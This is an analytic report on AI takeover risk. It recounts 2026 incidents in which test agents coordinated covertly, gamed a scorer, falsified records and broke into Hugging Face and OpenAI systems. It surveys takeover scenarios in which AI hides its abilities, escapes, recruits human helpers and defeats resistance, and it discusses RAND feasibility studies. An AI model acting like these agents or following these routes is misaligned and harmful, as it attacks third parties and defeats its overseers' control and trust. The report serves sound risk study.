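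All of this concerns people who use AI to attack other people. In a takeover, the AI used to search for flaws might be misaligned and leave some in place. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk.

### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade people could get them to do things software can't, such as giving it access to systems it can't break into. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

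An earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 British participants, gives some idea of why. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the most persuasive models filled their conversations with factual claims, and that tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

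The 2026 result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to the limit in persuasion. But their forecast was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and persuading someone to donate to a good cause is a weak test of that. Nobody has measured how often an AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station, and doing so ethically would be hard.

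An AI could recruit helpers even if almost everyone refused. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, a million conversations would produce a hundred helpers. But the other 999,900 people would have refused, and even a few of them calling the police could expose the AI. It would do better to choose its targets carefully, or to ask for things that don't sound like helping an AI attack humanity.

### Paid work and allies

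Most people do what they are paid to do without asking about the larger purpose. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, and people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the shelves at its request. Claude lost money. Staff talked it into discounts fairly easily, and it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The experiment is evidence that an AI can direct physical work when everyone has agreed to let it.

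People have committed serious crimes for employers who stayed hidden. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and both said they had thought they were on a prank show. In 2024, men working for Russia's Wagner Group, which had recruited their leader online, burned a London warehouse holding aid for Ukraine. An AI could in principle get people to commit crimes like these without meeting them. But the police caught the perpetrators in both cases, and a campaign that needed thousands of such jobs would leave behind many witnesses and payments.

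AI agents sometimes target people without being told to. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a hacking test at the institute took sustained action against real people.

Some people might help an AI because they care about it. In 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and put it in touch with a lawyer. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. There is no sign that either model planned this. A more capable model that did plan it could have many sincere defenders by the time anyone wanted to switch it off, including voters and employees of the organisations making the decision. Other people might side with an AI against their human rivals, as the Tlaxcalans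 sided with Cortés against the Aztecs.

The most ordinary way for an AI to gain access requires no deception. Companies connect agents to their email, code and payment systems because this saves work, and each connection gives an agent access that an attacker would have to steal. If an electricity company let AI run its control room and then dismissed the engineers who knew how to operate the substations by hand, the company itself would have removed two of the main limits on an AI's reach.

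## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their permissions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, which hit a real company rather than the simulated victims used in laboratory tests and cyber ranges.

### A test with impossible tasks

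OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

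Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

The agents could install software through a service they all shared. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed others using the service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying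 the agents' messages and records.

The agents soon worked out how to find the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool that check.

Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release confidential data, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon, they were running their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they eventually did so on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories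 and some internal data.

The attack ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How long it took people to react

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's own timeline shows how many there were:

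| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages during training, then reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and resumed testing |
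| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

Nine days after data was first stolen from Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

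OpenAI responded faster on 19 July, but still slowly compared with the agents. It received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained full control of a machine outside their test environment. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

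This is good evidence that people may react too late, although the agents' speed was only part of the reason. In June, responders saw what was happening but decided it wasn't serious enough to stop the test. In July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its importance. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

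OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

### What the agents were trying to get

The main evidence of the agents' motives is the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

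| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials in general | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune reported in July.

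The 66 agents with a general interest in computers or credentials fit the thesis of instrumental convergence. They had no final goal that involved Hugging Face, but they expected more access to be useful, often without a clear idea of how. One of the leading attackers hoped to find records of other agents' earlier attempts at its task, and reasoned that the records might contain new ideas even if all those attempts had failed.

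Some agents also risked their own chance of passing to help the others. An agent that had finished its task could no longer report back, so other agents recruited volunteers to set up messages that the scorer would trigger after the volunteer had finished. Doing this could easily make the volunteer fail. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant but eventually concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it already believed it had spoiled its own score, so it had less to lose.

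This cooperation supports Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI systems might work together, and the investigators saw no sign of agents pursuing only their own tasks while letting others do the work. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, trained to collaborate and stuck on similar problems, so their behaviour is much weaker evidence that AI systems from different companies, with different goals, would do the same.

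Most of the agents understood the rules. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Agents also stopped a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it would be manipulation. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, and none that tried.

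OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The copy scored well, so training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating, searching for unauthorised access and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common during training runs that contributed to the model. Christiano warns about this process, which here occurred in a company's ordinary training rather than in an experiment designed to produce it. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

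### Faulty tests and the agents' own choices

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. In AISI tests with live internet access, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano has drawn attention to an AISI test in which a Claude agent tried to put malicious code into a publicly shared software package.

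An agent can attack a real company by mistake if its instructions say that everything it can reach is part of a test and someone has accidentally connected the test to the internet. Much of the blame then lies with the people who set up the test. The number of organisations harmed is therefore a poor measure of how willing the models were to break rules. It matters more whether an agent had reason to know that its target was off limits.

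People at OpenAI used a test that contained impossible tasks, which its developers had included by mistake. They also gave the agents a service that let them find one another, and resumed testing after the warnings. But the agents chose to attack Hugging Face, although many of them had written that the attack was outside their task. AISI's figures also suggest that internet access alone wasn't enough to cause trouble, since agents took no recorded unsanctioned action in 112 of the runs.

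OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the models in the test. In preliminary experiments, it found that the standing instructions and software it uses in those products could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the exercise. This is encouraging for customers but less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, in which the most capable models would first run inside the company, often before it had finished training them or adding safeguards.

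### How close it came to a takeover attempt

According to the introduction to his published lectures, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover. The agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, organised themselves, tampered with the systems that judged them and took control of computers belonging to the company that ran them. He adds that they lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't see people as obstacles.

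A narrower interpretation is that the agents were just trying very hard to pass a test. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, suggested that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all be useful ways to complete a task. On this view, the agents used Hugging Face to complete their task, attracted attention and lost their access. But Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot".

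The narrower reading fits the agents' motives better. Interest in the break-in declined when it produced nothing useful about the scorer. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. After Hugging Face cut them off, some agents just waited for access to return or told the others that a password no longer worked. An AI that wanted lasting control of the company would probably have tried harder to keep its access.

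But the two readings are compatible. Christiano argues that a desire for high scores could eventually lead to a takeover, so his argument doesn't require the agents to have wanted power for its own sake. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”* (2026) quotes him as saying that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle". The July agents thought that a machine would grade them, so they had little reason to treat people as obstacles. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if they had expected a person to check their work and fail them.

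The evidence on concealment has the same problem. The investigators found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they studied had falsified part of those records, though only in small and obvious tests, and at least 20 per cent had shown an interest in doing so. These agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to deceive people. The clearest were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. The agents also left more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI could read once it looked.

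This is reassuring, but the records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of them. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The agents' coordination was impressive but uneven. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents developed rules for vetoing one another's plans and a way to prove who had written a message. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and others repeatedly made confident predictions that were wrong. Their largest projects all depended on their mistaken belief about the scorer. A group attempting a takeover against people who were fighting back would need to make far fewer errors to succeed.

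A much more capable group might not make them. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano told reporters the harms so far were "very small-scale", but that more powerful systems could do irreversible damage. In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many people will doubt that such an incident could grow out of control. He lists several ways it might end better: the AI could get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, decide that the risks were too great, or be noticed in time. The July agents did lose interest in Hugging Face, but they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, so we don't know whether success would have satisfied them.

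### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI chose which events they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, although they said no removal important to their conclusions went undisclosed. Their findings cover mainly 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI for information about the warnings in May and June and the attack on its own systems after 13 July. Anthropic also disclosed its own incidents, and AISI reported on its own tests.

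A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants broader investigations, which would examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For the July agents, that would mean running the model again in safe simulations, for example one where a person is the obstacle to a passing score. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

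## Written scenarios and exercises of a human defeat

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and many stopped pursuing the break-in when it didn't help. Several writers have imagined how a more capable AI could continue from there until nobody could stop it. To write such a story, they have to fill the gaps between the five claims, which lets readers see which gaps are hardest to fill, though the stories aren't evidence that a takeover will happen.

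### AI that escapes

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the classic scenario in four phases. At first, the AI depends on the researchers who are building it. Then it becomes better than they are at improving AI and makes itself superintelligent. Next it prepares in secret, acting docile while it hides its abilities and gets onto the internet by hacking or by persuading its keepers to let it. Finally, once it is too strong to need secrecy, it acts in the open. It might kill people to prevent resistance, or destroy their environment by covering it with its own projects.

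Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any he could describe. He may be right, but this makes his scenario hard to criticise, because a defender can answer any objection to a step by saying that the AI would have found another way. Later scenarios are more detailed.

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in 2025. In his story, a company automates its own research and within months has a model whose reasoning the staff can't read. The model gains control of the computers that train it and places copies of itself outside the company. It then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases a disease that kills most people. Human collaborators help it build its own industry, and it keeps a small number of people alive. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction,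 and doesn't expect progress to be that fast.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, imagine a company that lets its new model, Sable, work on famous maths problems overnight on a huge number of chips. Sable becomes much more capable during the run, gets a copy of itself out of the company, and runs it on other computers. It makes money and works through people, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI. At first it avoids making itself much cleverer, because a cleverer successor might not share its goals. Instead it causes a pandemic of cancers. People give AI more and more chips and robots to find treatments, until Sable no longer needs people.

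### AI that people put in charge

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario, the AI hardly needs to escape because people give it what it needs. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By mid-2027, AI agents have made its research on algorithms ten times as fast, and they go on to create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the news leaks to the press. The oversight committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese rival is close behind.

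The story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. In the "race" ending, the committee narrowly votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself rather than the company, and the US government comes to rely on the successor's advice. Officials fear China, so they let the successor build robots and weapons in enormous numbers. The American and Chinese AI systems then make a deal with each other, which people take for a peace treaty. By 2030, the robots can run the economy without human help, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

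*AI 2027* describes how its team worked. They wrote one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded the result and started again. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome.

Paul Christiano gave his version in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026. In the second lecture, he argued that AI could soon improve much faster. He cited a test in which AI systems attempt freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the systems did less than 2 per cent of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40 per cent. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years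 there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

*Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (El Diario de Sonora, 2026) describes the takeover he imagines as a process of growing power. The AI first takes control of one company, then spreads over the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies. Its advantages are in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Hacking gets it into the systems people depend on, and robots would eventually let it do without human labor.

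Political disagreement would delay action against the AI. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's remark that the AI could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power, and some would oppose the shutdown in good faith.

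| | Bostrom | Clymer | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027*, race ending | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Probably fast or moderate | Months | One sudden jump, then a pause | About a year | Possibly months |
| First foothold | The project that built it | The company's own computers | Computers outside the company | The company's research, then the government | The company that runs it |
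| Use of networks | To get out and prepare | To hide copies abroad | To make money and find helpers | Small, since people connect it | To spread to other companies |
| Human helpers | Keepers it persuades | Collaborators in its industry | People it pays or deceives | Officials who trust it | Allies from rival groups |
| Moment of no return | It no longer needs secrecy | Its copies are beyond recall | Survivors depend on AI for treatment | The government relies on it | It has spread past the first company |
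| Step most open to failure | Hiding its abilities from its makers | Starting a war and coming through it intact | Going unnoticed for months | Overseers carrying on despite the evidence | Spreading faster than people respond |

Most of the authors don't name a moment of no return or a weakest step, so the last two rows are interpretations.

### Chances to stop it

In all of these stories, there is a period when people could stop the AI, but they fail to. Critics doubt that people would keep failing. In Shapira's debate *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman expects AI to cause serious but survivable harm first, which would give people "an opportunity to stop things". He imagines one company warning OpenAI that its AI is out of control and, if OpenAI can't stop it, the president ordering drone strikes. Shapira replies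 that he can't see anyone who actually has a stop button.

The events of July 2026 give each of them some support. A smaller failure came before any catastrophe, and OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards. But OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June and let the testing continue, much as the committee does in *AI 2027*.

AI might also skip the smaller failures. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) lists ways for an AI to get undeserved high scores, from flattering its graders to faking records, taking over a server and finally disempowering everyone who could correct it. If people will eventually discover and penalise the milder tricks, an AI seeking high scores would be making a mistake by using them. An AI that understood this would either behave well or wait for a trick that nobody could undo. Christiano therefore thought it fairly likely that people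 wouldn't see a steady escalation. Since then, agents have faked records and taken over servers, which suggests that today's models often don't reason this far ahead, though a more capable model might.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection. He argues that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can rebuild the world's industry by 2030, people with slightly weaker AI should also have much better protection against disease, hacking and manipulation by then. The race ending does have this gap. But the defenders would need AI they could trust, and in the story the AI they trust most is planning to kill them. They would also have to put the defences in place before the attack.

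The number of competing developers matters a great deal, because rival AI systems might expose one another's plots or make a deal that harms people. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, begins with three leading American companies instead of one.

Competition could also take away the option of stopping development. Christiano worries that a foreign government will steal an advanced model just as its developer decides that going further is unsafe. The developer would then have to choose between continuing work it considered dangerous and watching a rival continue it. According to Gibbs, Christiano calls this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation.

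### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a quite different path to human defeat, one that requires no plot, no intelligence explosion and no AI that wants power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions can manage without most people and have less reason to look after them. The paper compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue, where a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore what they want.

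Each step could be voluntary. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors have, and a ministry does so because the results are better. The losses reinforce one another. As people earn a smaller share of income, they have less political influence, which makes it harder to pass laws that would protect their income. The process could take decades, and nobody could identify the point at which it became irreversible.

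One reply is that people could tell their AI to protect their interests, if it does what they ask. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that economic usefulness isn't people's only source of influence. But voting protects people only as long as elections decide who governs, and a government with AI police and soldiers could more easily ignore an election. The few people who owned or commanded the AI might also keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, which would be a disaster for most people but not an AI takeover.

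Gradual change could also make a sudden takeover possible. In his 2023 talk, Christiano assumed that before anything went wrong, AI would already be running factories, data centres and most investment firms, writing most code and fighting wars. Few people would understand these activities in detail, so AI would mostly have to monitor other AI. He thought these systems would probably win if they all turned against people at once, whereas people would probably have been fine if every AI system of 2023 had done so. He expects even a good future to pass through this stage of widespread AI use, and hopes that people will enter it only when they have good reason to trust the systems.

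### Playing the parts

A story's author decides everything that happens in it, but in a tabletop exercise different people decide what each side does, so the outcome can surprise the organisers. Players take roles such as a president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of these exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They compare their project to the US military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan.

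Intelligence Rising is an older game, in which teams play governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions held over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the situation unstable. Players often reached international agreements, but these didn't always hold. Poor cybersecurity could change which team was ahead. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

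Both groups used the games to find patterns, not to measure how often people lose control. Any such rate would depend heavily on the rules. For example, if the facilitator rolls a die and the AI is misaligned on any roll from one to four, about two-thirds of the games will have a misaligned AI before anyone makes a choice. If half of 43 games ended in a loss of control, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Playing a thousand more games would shrink that margin, but the rate would still depend largely on the die rolls.

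A person cannot convincingly play an opponent far cleverer than any person, so the AI in these games is probably too weak. But whoever plays the AI may attack because it makes the game more fun, and people who come to a game about AI risk expect trouble.

The games are better evidence about human decisions. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on whether a frightened committee continues to use an AI that it has reason to distrust. If experienced officials often made that choice in a game, it would be harder to dismiss that step as contrived. But they might be more careful if the danger were real.

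### Why a detailed story feels likely

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment in 1982 that applies to all these scenarios. They asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the next year, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's average was about three times as high, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

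A takeover story supplies many causes. Suppose it has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of going the AI's way if the earlier ones did:

> 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. If it has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 17 per cent chance. A sixth step with the same chance would lower that to about 12 per cent.

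Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but he thinks detailed ones are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely. The team aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail.

However, 17 per cent would be the chance of that particular story, not of a takeover. An AI that failed to start a war might find another way to weaken its opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you. The comparison works if the AI is that much stronger and has as many ways to win in the world as a program has on a chessboard, but both conditions are disputed.

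How much the other routes add depends on which steps they share. Suppose every route needs AI to become very capable and to have goals that conflict with ours. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of both is 49 per cent. Each route then needs three more steps of its own, with a combined chance of 34 per cent. With one route, the total is 17 per cent, as before. With four independent routes, the chance that at least one works, given the two shared steps, is 81 per cent, and the total rises to 40 per cent. Adding more routes can't raise the total above 49 per cent, because they all need both shared steps.

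Christiano told an audience member who objected to one part of his story that you could remove almost any single part and some risk would remain. That is true of most of the details, such as how widely companies have deployed AI, but not of the conflict of goals. Arguments about whether training produces dangerous goals therefore matter more than arguments about drones or forged messages.

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. A sceptic can divide any event into ten steps, give each a 70 per cent chance and arrive at about 3 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who do it often forget that each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. An AI that gets through the early steps is probably very capable, which raises its chances at the later ones.

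### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were about on schedule. In the story, AI overtakes people at everything by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would take about 51 months and happen around the middle of 2029.

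The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some caution, though the result they reported was unflattering. The title *AI 2027* has also led to misunderstandings, and since November 2025 the scenario has carried a note explaining that 2027 was the single year the team thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The team also thought that the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, it would take five years, giving people much more time to respond.

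Later evidence fits the scenario's timetable for AI research better. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of the company's 2026 model can double the pace, and its successor can triple it. METR's central estimate for October 2026 implies that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms. If that is right, and AI sped up only the work on algorithms, they were improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would have without AI. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast, and algorithmic progress about 1.4 times. The scenario's speed-up for 2026, between 1.5 and 2 times, falls between 1.4 and 2.4, although METR's estimate covers only one company.

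Accurate predictions about research speed give little support to the later part of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their account is much better grounded through the end of 2026, because that part mostly extends existing trends. The AI's loyalty to its own kind, the treaty and the killings all come later.

Some events have differed from the story in ways that matter for the danger. No single company has had a secure lead like OpenBrain's. At the start of 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its newest model could probably survive on its own if it escaped, but doesn't know whether it would try. In reality, AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, months before that date, and nothing similar happens in the story's 2026. Misbehaviour therefore appeared earlier than Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined, but people could see it while the AI was still weak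 enough to stop.

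## Feasibility studies of defeating humanity and of stopping an AI

Someone writing a takeover scenario can just assume that a disease kills nearly everyone, or that nobody manages to switch the AI off. In 2025, the American research organisation RAND published two studies that examine such steps more closely, one on whether an AI could kill everyone and the other on whether a government could stop an AI that had spread around the world.

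### RAND's extinction study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by trying to refute it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that people seemed to his team too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all. The team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate, but not whether it would try.

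| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Too few warheads to reach everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered disease | The team couldn't rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the pandemic |
| Changing the climate | Yes, in principle | An AI would have to hide chemical manufacturing on a huge scale |

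Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild.

Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, whereas the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), says only that the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely. The AI would have difficulty killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand.

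The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. But people could produce such gases without AI, and the team found it unclear what part an AI would play.

The team concluded that in every case the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

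The study is better evidence about its three cases than about extinction in general, because an AI might use a method the team never considered. The team acknowledges that an AI might also combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone.

### Why a takeover requires less

Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the Netherlands in May 1940. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered.

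This understates what the conquest took, since German troops were already fighting across the country. The Dutch also got their country back five years later because armies elsewhere had fought on. A lasting AI takeover would have to leave nobody able to fight on. The objection is still sound, because taking over requires defeating organised resistance, which is much easier than finding every survivor. A comment under the reply adds that an AI in secure control could cause extinction later, by any means and without hurrying.

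A takeover doesn't require an AI that can run without people, because people could go on maintaining it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says today's systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before they could cause a loss of control. It doesn't list replacing the people who run power stations among these requirements.

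*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, which means it traces how something could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail. It distinguishes between extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. In one sequence, a dangerous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. RAND's extinction study mostly concerns recovery, so it provides little evidence on whether people could have stopped the AI earlier.

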